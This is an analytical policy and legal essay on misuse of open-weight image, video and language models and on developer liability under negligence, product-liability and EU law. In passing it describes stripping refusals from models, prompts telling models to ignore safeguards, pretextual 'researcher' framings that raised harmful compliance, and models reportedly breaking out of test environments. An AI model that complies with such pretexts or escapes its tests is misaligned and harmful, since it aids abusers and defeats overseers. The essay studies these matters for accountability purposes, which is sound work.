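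Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of models imitating celebrities jumped that month. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux adapters in the CivitAI sample imitated real people. Across the whole sample, the share was 29 percent for Flux variants and 7 percent for Stable Diffusion variants.

The timing suggests that a developer's decision to release a model can increase this kind of misuse, even when older models are already available. That counts against the excuse that one more release changes nothing. The timing is weaker evidence about safeguards, because Hawkins and colleagues attribute the increase to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning, which honest users also wanted. Black Forest Labs had two years of Stable Diffusion's history from which to foresee the misuse.

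### Ten video generators

In a study published in December 2025 and revised the following month, Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025, and measured how often people used each family for sexual content.

They searched for each family's name in three Reddit forums on AI art and three on AI-made sexual content, and counted the results. They searched for models on CivitAI, and on a site that archives CivitAI's models to escape moderation, with the filter for sexual content off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual results. They also counted videos on CivitAI, using three explicit search words to find the sexual ones.

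The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, then its share of the ordinary results. A dash means the researchers had no figure.

| Model family | Reddit results | Models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
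| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| SeedVR2 | 0% / 4.7% | 0.1% / 0.2% | – |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% / 7.9% | 0.7% / 0.8% | Under 0.1% / under 0.1% |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% / 7.7% | 4.0% / 5.6% | – |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% / 10.1% | – | – |
| Cosmos | 0.1% / 6.0% | 3.0% / 3.7% | – |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4.4% | 0.7% / 13.6% | – |

On CivitAI, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos and 91 percent of the ordinary ones, because nearly everyone who made videos with these models used Wan, whatever they were making. The Reddit results are more informative, because Wan's share of the sexual results there was two and a half times its share of the ordinary ones.

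The paper also lists HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video among the models that people use disproportionately for sexual content. This claim seems too strong because each exceeds its ordinary share on only one of the three measures. Search results are a crude measure because "Mochi" is also a Japanese rice cake and "Cosmos" is a common word, so some results presumably had nothing to do with video generators.

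All these figures are for sexual content in general, which the researchers used as a stand-in for non-consensual imagery. Non-consensual imagery is hard to study directly because searching for it raises ethical and legal problems, and people mostly make and share it in private. Some sexual videos are cartoons, which makes the stand-in less accurate. The researchers checked for this and found no model in the group that people used disproportionately for cartoons. But a realistic video of an invented person is not abuse of anyone either, and the proportion of such videos may differ between models.

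The paper also checked the ten families' technical reports for precautions. Four mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph, and one mentioned testing for sexual content. None described a staged release or reported testing the model after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing.

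Some developers may have run the tests even though the researchers found no report of them. The researchers read only reports in English, and companies may withhold details that critics could use against them. Still, the misuse of Stable Diffusion was well known in the field by 2025, and testing a fine-tuned copy of a new model is the obvious way to find out whether people would misuse it in the same way.

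The precautions that developers reported do not correspond to how much their models were misused. Alibaba reported that it had scored and filtered all its training data for sexual content, yet Wan was the model most consistently associated with such content. The report on LTX-Video mentioned no precautions, yet the model barely appeared in the sexual forums on Reddit. Stable Video Diffusion's licence had at least a paragraph on non-consensual imagery, yet the model had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or Wan may make the best videos. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclosed too little for them to analyse the link between precautions and harm directly. Their claim that company choices predictably shape misuse therefore rests largely on evidence from Stable Diffusion and on research into safeguards, and only a little on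 the ten video models.

### Grok and the limits of hosting

A developer that keeps its weights private can still allow the same abuse. Elon Musk's company xAI deliberately let users make sexual videos with Grok Imagine, its hosted image and video generator. When Kamachee and colleagues searched the same Reddit forums for Grok in November 2025, it accounted for 12.7 percent of the sexual results but a larger share of the ordinary ones. They concluded that its use skewed less toward sexual content than Wan's did. That comparison is shaky because it uses a much lower ratio for Wan than their main results do, and they do not explain the difference.

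In late December 2025, users began making large numbers of sexual images of real people with Grok's image-editing feature. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to an analysis the paper cites.

Nobody has a comparable figure for Stable Diffusion or Wan, because people run those models on their own computers, so the Grok figure doesn't show that Grok did more harm. The episode does show that a company hosting its own model can prevent misuse but may not choose to. Accountability is also much simpler here than for a released model, because xAI trained the model, ran it and set its rules, and no one else modified it before it reached users.

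### Language models without their refusals

People who modify language models mostly remove refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Other people had repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Just over half of the copies came from three accounts.

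Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of its internals. In late 2025, a free tool reduced the task to a single command, and the average number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A developer that releases a popular language model can now be practically certain that somebody will remove its refusals.

People who modify models seem to choose them for their popularity. Meta's Llama accounted for about half of the altered Western models with a known origin, and Alibaba's Qwen for four-fifths of the Chinese ones. 10a Labs thinks modifiers choose Qwen because it is widely used. If so, careful refusal training by the developer makes little difference, which is consistent with the experiments in which tampering worked on every model.

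The counts are rough, because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its work against human judgement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face by July 2025, which is almost exactly the sum of the originals and copies in the later count. The match is a coincidence, because the two teams counted different things. Lin and colleagues included models that their developers had released without safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had nearly 20 million downloads.

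Lin and colleagues also put harmful requests to a sample of models. The uncensored models answered without refusing 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the models with safeguards. A pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, published in July 2026, found a larger difference in a very small sample. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

The same benchmark suggests that many people would not need an altered model. It covered 27 models, most of them unaltered, and about a third of all answers gave real help towards violence. When the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Each test allowed only one attempt, so a persistent user would probably have got further. Removing a model's refusals adds less danger if a simple lie often gets round them.

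Applications built with altered models are closer to actual misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest, which included chatbots and document-processing programs, could serve good or bad purposes. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

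Developers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began months before the one-command tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models at home. If 10a Labs is right that the growth and these improvements are connected, convenience drove use more than the supply of altered models did. The field studies of crime give reason to expect this, but it is an argument for acting on distribution, because the original developer does not control how easily people can obtain a copy.

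For *Silent Brothers*, an early-2026 survey of models in use, the security company SentinelLABS and the firm Censys scanned the internet for 293 days. They found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running models through Ollama. At least 201 carried standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. These instructions were prompts and did not change the weights, so they may be evidence of misuse but not of modification.

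Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the researchers could see the instructions in only about a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. The survey recorded how people had set up their models, not what they did with them, so it does not show how many were misused. It also covered only people who had left their computers open to the internet, which a careful criminal would avoid.

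Microsoft told Reuters that before it releases a model, it assesses the risks of people hosting the model themselves and exposing it to the internet. Once one large developer does this routinely, others will struggle to argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen those risks.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, has described the most recent misuse. At the start of November 2026, officials said software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws at a time, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’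 in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers used programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security testers originally built such programs to check their clients' defences. The agency said attacks had become cheaper because these programs were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that run on a company's own computers, so hosted models contributed too. The agency did not say how many attacks involved each kind of model, or whether anyone had modified the open models.

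The agency did say that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. On this account, AI mainly supplied labour. Filtering out specialist hacking knowledge would do little to prevent this, since a model that is good at routine computer work can still try one known weakness after another. The agency's advice was for defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most of the effort into defence.

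These reports matter mostly for future releases, because any developer who releases a model with strong hacking abilities after November 2026 has had an official warning about how attackers use such models. But the warning does not show that any particular precaution by a developer would have stopped any of the attacks. Artex, the program that was attracting the most attention, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, but even in that case Martin names only the program, not the model it used.

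### From an altered model to a victim

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points to a growing body of technical work on how people who modify a model can increase its risk. Documented cases that link a specific modification to a specific person's injury are much harder to find.

Making that connection requires showing which model the offender used, that someone had modified it, and that the original would have refused or failed. The last point is often easy to show with fake nudes, because an unmodified model usually cannot reproduce a private person's likeness. It is nearly impossible to show with a phishing email, because the original would have written the email too. Proving the first two points usually depends on what is on the offender's computer.

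Researchers have reported a link between GPT-J, an early open-weight language model, and WormGPT, a chatbot that its makers advertised on criminal forums. Even this case does not show that anyone removed a safeguard, because GPT-J dates from before refusal training was common, and Lin and colleagues list it among the uncensored models.

The number of models available doesn't show how many non-consensual images people make with them, and Hawkins and colleagues say that sites like CivitAI cannot provide that statistic. The celebrity models on CivitAI were downloaded about 430 times each on average, but a person who downloads one may make thousands of pictures or none.

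Other figures measure harm to victims more directly. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Kamachee and colleagues report that an American clearing house for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Those reports also cover other offences, such as using AI to write guides to grooming, and the increase may partly reflect greater awareness. Neither figure identifies the models used, so nobody can work out how much of the harm a given release caused. Police forces could help by recording which models they find on seized computers.

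The gap matters more for compensation claims than for a duty of precaution, which depends on foreseeable misuse. A woman seeking compensation from the developer may have to prove which model made the picture of her, and the picture may contain no evidence of this.

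## Court cases and liability law on supplying tools that others misuse

Even a woman who can prove which model made a picture of her has to sue under law that judges and legislators mostly developed for cars, guns and chemicals. In the United States and Britain, the most general claim she can bring is negligence. Judges built negligence law case by case, so they can apply it to a new technology without waiting for a statute.

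### The four steps of a negligence claim

The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage of a kind that courts compensate.

Duty is usually the easiest step. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American companies by default owe reasonable care to everyone whose person or property they foreseeably put at risk, so the claimant need not be a customer. But Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Exceptions apply to those who have custody of the wrongdoer or who actively increased the danger. A developer has no custody of its users, so the claimant would have to argue that publishing the model increased the danger.

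A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care. According to Choi, even an unpaid hobbyist cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry custom is no defence if the whole industry is too careless. But nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research. A court could plausibly fault an image developer that never considered filtering out pornography, since OpenAI had filtered it out by April 2022, but would be unlikely to fault one for lacking the removable modules that researchers have only begun to test.

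Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is not too remote. An intervening act can make the connection too remote.

The damage requirement excludes many claims over AI misuse. Choi explains that the standard injuries are bodily harm and property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and for distress without physical effects, though they have become somewhat less strict about distress. Fraud mostly causes financial loss and fake nudes mostly cause distress, so these everyday harms fit negligence law less well than a biological attack would. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

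### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

Two British cases reached different results on liability for harm done by third parties. In 1962, young offenders on a training exercise slipped away while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the Home Office could be liable, because the supervisors were in charge of the boys and should have guarded against an escape by boat. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, because it was not in charge of the teenagers and did not know that people had been lighting fires there.

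American courts often use a similar principle. If the chance of a third party's crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse the defendant.

This principle favours a claimant who argues that the developer ignored an obvious kind of misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let such claims go to a jury, because AI companies themselves warn of serious misuse. They caution that judges treat foreseeability flexibly, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so courts in different states may well rule differently on AI.

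A developer has a stronger defense when someone else has modified the model, but how much stronger depends on the modification. Choi considers unforeseeability a better argument when retraining has greatly changed the model's behavior. The argument would help a developer if someone had trained its language model to be an expert on a subject missing from the original training data. It would help much less if someone had only removed the model's refusals, since people now routinely do this to popular models.

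### Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost

In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man who should have been aboard was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Since a precaution seldom removes all of a risk, a more useful version of the Hand formula counts only the reduction:

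a precaution is owed if B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and L is the loss if the harm happens. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it makes the reasoning behind "reasonable care" easier to inspect.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is deciding whether to filter sexual images out of an image model's training data. Filtering costs $1 million, and artists and other legitimate users lose $2 million of value in the first year, so the burden of filtering, B, is $3 million. During that year, 10,000 people try to make a fake nude, and each success does $5,000 of harm. Without the filter, every attempt succeeds.

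Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the filter blocks 60 percent of attempts and that 30 percent of the blocked people succeed with another tool. The probability that an attempt ends in a fake nude falls from 100 to 58 percent. The filter then prevents 0.42 × $5,000 × 10,000, or $21 million, of harm, which is seven times its burden. The table shows how this result changes with what else people can download.

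| Invented situation | Chance of harm per attempt, with the filter | Harm prevented in the first year | Is the $3 million filter owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of blocked people succeed elsewhere | 58% | $21 million | Clearly |
| The same, but an altered copy appears after a month and 90% of those who would have given up use it | 92.7% | $3.7 million | Narrowly |
| A rival's unguarded model is just as good, and 95% of blocked people succeed with it | 97% | $1.5 million | No |

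The calculation needs no special rule for marginal risk, because only the reduction in harm counts. The result also depends on the value a jury puts on the injury. In the last row, the filter prevents 300 fake nudes, so it would be worth its burden if each did more than $10,000 of harm. Masha's Law, an American statute for victims of child sexual exploitation, lets a victim claim a fixed $150,000.

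The last row also shows that judging developers one at a time lets each one make the excuse that someone else would release an unguarded model anyway. Hand dealt with a related excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios, but he held that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. His reasoning defeats the excuse that nobody else filters, but a developer could still argue that filtering would be useless because nobody else does it.

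A victim could lose even in the first row, where the developer was plainly careless. She has to show that a filter would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If her only evidence is the averages, the probability is 42 percent, and she loses. Every other victim would lose for the same reason, although a filter would have prevented $21 million of harm.

She might do better by arguing about displacement. The filter would have stopped 60 percent of offenders from using this developer's model, and defendants can't usually escape liability by showing that somebody else would have committed the same wrong. If the court accepts that a picture from another model would have been a separate injury, the chance that the filter would have prevented hers becomes 60 percent, and she wins. I don't know of a decision that settles this for AI models. Evidence about the particular offender, such as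 that he was fourteen and had never used any other tool, could matter more than either percentage.

If she can't identify the model at all, an American precedent might help. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it, and California's highest court let them recover from the manufacturers according to market share. But those manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas image models differ in their safeguards, and nobody has reliable figures on how many fake nudes each one produces.

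### What the Supreme Court has required of suppliers

Claimants often allege that the supplier helped someone else break the law, rather than that it was careless. The US Supreme Court has decided four important cases of this kind since 2005. In each, it required more for liability than the supplier's knowledge that some customers would misuse the product.

Grokster distributed free software for copying files directly between users' computers, and most of the copying was piracy. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. The justices found evidence of that aim in Grokster's efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier piracy service, in its advertising income, which grew with use, and in its failure to develop a filter. They added that a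 missing filter could support other evidence of that aim but would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided the group by letting it use their services and recommending its content. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The Court held that providing a generic service that terrorists also used did not meet that standard.

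In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun companies had aided dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted, and that failing to supervise the dealers was at most indifference. Nor did making military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names prove a criminal purpose, since many law-abiding people buy them.

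*Cox v. Sony* is the hardest of the four cases for claimants. Record companies had repeatedly told Cox, an internet provider, which of its customers' accounts were sharing pirated music, and Cox continued to serve many of them. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Claimants can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

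The original developer of a general-purpose model is in a better legal position than Cox, because it usually doesn't know who is misusing its model. A modifier who publishes a model for undressing women is in a much worse position, because he has tailored it to the abuse.

Marketing can also affect an original developer's liability. In August 2024, a federal court let artists pursue a claim that Stability AI had induced copyright infringement, because its chief executive's comments could plausibly show intent, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

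These rulings concern aiding a crime, so they do not settle whether a developer was negligent. Negligence is a company's own wrong rather than a share in someone else's, and proving it does not require showing that the company wanted the harm. Mexico had to argue that gun makers aided crimes only because a 2005 statute bars most ordinary claims against them over crimes committed with their guns. Congress has passed no such statute for AI developers. Still, judges in negligence cases may also hesitate to hold suppliers responsible for what strangers do, as some did in gun cases before 2005.

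### The case against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

A lawsuit in northern California may test several of these arguments. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, announced the case in March on behalf of three victims whose photographs somebody turned into child sexual abuse material. The suit named only xAI, the maker of Grok, and alleged that the company profited partly by licensing its model to other apps.

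In July two more plaintiffs joined the suit, and Stability AI became a defendant. xAI had by then renamed itself SpaceXAI. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the five plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance (a harm to the public at large). They want money and better safeguards. Lieff Cabraser proposes two nationwide classes, one for people whose childhood images were misused through Grok and one for people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models.

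The allegations about Grok concern a hosted service. According to the complaint, a Wyoming woman's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from one photograph taken when she was about 11. SpaceXAI allegedly sent one report to the American clearing house for child exploitation, which left out the abusive images and the man's internet address, and then failed to answer investigators. If so, SpaceXAI, as the host, had the power to stop the man and help the police find him, and it can hardly describe itself as the distant supplier of a tool.

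Stability AI had no such powers over copies of its model that people ran elsewhere. According to the complaint, the man who targeted the three original plaintiffs had an app on his phone that relied on Stability AI's tools. Their case therefore depends on what the company did before release: the data it chose, the safeguards it built and the version it published.

The plaintiffs' best evidence may be Stable Diffusion 2.0. In many states, a claimant alleging a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and Stability AI had built one itself. The plaintiffs allege that the company removed the stronger restrictions from its next release because the safer model was unpopular. Michigan Public also cites research in which a later Stability AI model produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2. If internal documents confirm the motive, the company will struggle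 to argue that filtering was impossible or that nobody had thought of it.

Other parts of the claim look harder to prove. Lieff Cabraser says that Stability AI trained early models on data "known to contain CSAM" (child sexual abuse material), but researchers first reported finding such material in the LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, 16 months after the first Stable Diffusion was released. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what the company knew earlier. They also have to connect the app to a particular version of the model and show that better filtering would have made a difference. The same three plaintiffs had first sued over Grok alone. Both allegations may be true, since an app can use more than one model, but the change shows how hard it is for a victim to find out which model made a picture.

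Stability AI told reporters that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". SpaceXAI did not respond to them. Gizmodo reports Elon Musk's public position that people who make illegal content with Grok should face the same consequences as people who upload it. In July the company sued one user. In their defence, the companies could point to the offenders' intervening crimes, and they might also rely on Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubts that the statute covers AI output, because the system generates the content itself.

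The plaintiffs have not yet proved any of their allegations, and Stability AI's part of the case began only in July. A separate class action over Grok, covering adults as well as children, has moved further. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the company sought to transfer the case to Texas under X's terms of service and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. A judge refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Those decisions concern where and when the case goes ahead, so they reveal little about whether the company is liable.

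### Could a developer commit a crime?

Prosecutors generally have to prove more about a defendant's state of mind than negligence claimants do. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined how German law applies when somebody uses an image model to make child sexual abuse material. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars worked through scenarios that varied the model's purpose, its safeguards, and whether users downloaded it or used it as a service.

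They conclude that the user is normally the main offender if he acted intentionally, but the person responsible for the model may be liable for assisting him. This person could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, but not the company itself, because only individuals can commit crimes under German law. Carelessness is a crime only where a statute makes it one.

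Much therefore depends on what counts as intent. German law recognises conditional intent, which roughly means that a person recognised a possible result and accepted it. That definition alone might easily cover a developer who expects some users to make abuse material and publishes the model anyway, but German courts are more cautious about ordinary business activity. A supplier who merely thinks a crime possible is usually not an accomplice, unless the customer's criminal inclination was so obvious that the supplier was in effect supporting it. Under this rule, the developer of a general image model would have a good defence. The defence would be weaker for someone who advertised a model for sexual images and added a feature for sharing them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues count purpose, content moderation and sharing features among the relevant factors.

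American law on accomplices is stricter about purpose. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads site, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Several executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. A company that releases one general model to everyone resembles FedEx, while someone who tunes a model to a customer's abusive request resembles Backpage.

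Some American crimes require only recklessness, but manufacturers are rarely convicted. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted it. Criminal law seems suited to prosecuting people who build or promote a model for abuse, but poorly suited to deciding how much training data an ordinary developer should have filtered.

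### Whether tort law suits AI

Tort law is the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injuries, and lawyers disagree about which of its rules should apply to AI. Some scholars favour strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it lets judges consider benefits to people other than the developer. This matters especially for released models, because a company that gives away its weights collects only a small part of the value they create. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm.

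In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose using product liability instead. They argue that offenders are hard to find and usually can't pay, that Section 230 protects social networks, and that AI companies profit from the technology and are best placed to make it safer. They would consider a generator defectively designed if it lets people make sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals easily, anonymously and untraceably.

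This argument is persuasive for Grok, whose operator can identify accounts and mark images. It is harder to apply to a released model, which people can run anonymously and without marking the images. The practical question would then be whether the developer made the images harder to produce, for example by filtering its training data.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the labels. Choi points out that American courts now decide most product cases by asking what was reasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts have mostly treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical object, and that they rarely impose strict liability for a dangerous thing that has left the maker's possession. Both points make negligence the more likely basis for claims over released weights.

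Because AI methods change quickly, Choi thinks courts might judge developers by customary practice, as they judge doctors. This suggestion deserves more suspicion, because Kamachee and colleagues found that none of ten video developers had reported testing a harmfully fine-tuned copy before release. If the custom is not to run such tests, following it should not count as care. Choi allows for liability where a practice is obviously unacceptable, but courts would have to rely heavily on that exception.

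Under any rule based on fault, a developer that tests how easily people could misuse its model creates documents that a claimant can later use against it. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will therefore discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, although society relies on them to do so. A cautious company lawyer might advise against work like OpenAI's published attack on gpt-oss-120b. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require such tests and treat them as evidence of care.

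They also point out that a company can't pay damages greater than its own worth, that cases can take years, and that the companies most confident in their models may release the most, even if that confidence is foolish. They conclude that tort law should supplement regulation rather than replace it, and Ramakrishnan likewise wants independent experts or officials to check risks before release. Any safety rules a legislature passed would also matter in court, since judges treat breaking one as strong evidence of negligence.

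### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union takes a stricter approach to defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

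The directive expressly makes software a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but excludes mere source code from what counts as a product. A model that people can load and run seems much closer to finished software, though a developer might argue that a file of weights is like source code.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble says this includes some misuse, such as by an inattentive machine operator or by children. Deliberate blackmail is very different from those examples. But if a court does find a defect, Article 13 means the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. Claimants are likely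 to argue that a missing safeguard is a comparable flaw, while developers are likely to argue that a model that follows its user's instructions is working as intended.

The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, as the manufacturer of the modified version. The original developer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence looks strong if the modifier adds a new harmful ability, but if he removes the model's refusals in an afternoon, the claimant could argue that safeguards so easily removed were defective from the start. Courts will have to decide whether people are entitled to expect tamper resistance that nobody yet knows how to provide.

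Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption protects a hobbyist or university researcher who publishes a model for free, but it does not clearly protect a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Some open-weight licences may also be too restrictive to qualify as open source. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company can be liable for a defect in the model, while the model's makers remain exempt.

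The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. A woman who develops depression after a colleague circulates a fake nude of her might have a claim, but she might not if she suffers only humiliation. Someone who only loses money to a fraudster has no claim under the directive, and neither does a company after a ransomware attack. They have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

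Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country misses the deadline, its courts would have to apply the old national rules to victims' claims, interpreting them as far as possible in line with the new ones. The old rules will also continue to govern products put on the market before that date. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, so the new directive does not cover that release.

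## Policy options that bind the original developer

A court usually hears about a careless release only after someone has been hurt and has found the money to sue. Legislators can act sooner by setting requirements that developers must meet before they release a model. Members of the US Congress worked on at least five bills about advanced AI in 2026, but most of the bills' provisions fit hosted models better than released ones.

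### A statutory duty of reasonable care

The simplest option is a statute requiring developers to take reasonable care before every release. A public authority could enforce this duty without waiting for a victim, and it would not have to prove that a particular model made a particular picture, which is the hardest part of a private claim. The duty would still depend on whether the developer had a cheap and effective precaution available, so it would require much from the maker of an image model but little from the maker of a text model that people use for fraud.

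California's legislature passed a bill imposing such a duty, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

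The duty extended to versions that other people had modified. Only someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of the result. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, because stripping out refusals is cheap and predictable, whereas a modifier who spends $10 million is making something largely his own. But the bill counted only the cost of computing and not the cost of finding scarce data, which can be the larger expense for someone undoing a filter.

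Open-source developers objected to California's SB 1047 on the grounds that nobody can guarantee what strangers will do with published weights, but the bill only required developers to take reasonable care. Governor Newsom thought that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was right at least about fake intimate imagery. The bill would not have covered it, because Stable Diffusion cost a tiny fraction of the bill's $100 million threshold to train and a fake nude did not count as a "critical harm".

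Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 is narrower, covering image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Naming the product and the misuse makes "reasonable" much easier to apply, because a judge can look at what other image developers have filtered and what it cost them. Such a law can also cover cheap models.

Three members of the House have proposed the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline in November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on 2 December. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger rules. In announcing the outline, the sponsors mentioned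 models that had broken out of test environments, but not open weights or fine-tuned versions. If Congress wants a developer to answer for what a modifier does later, it should say so explicitly and draw a line at least as clear as the one in SB 1047.

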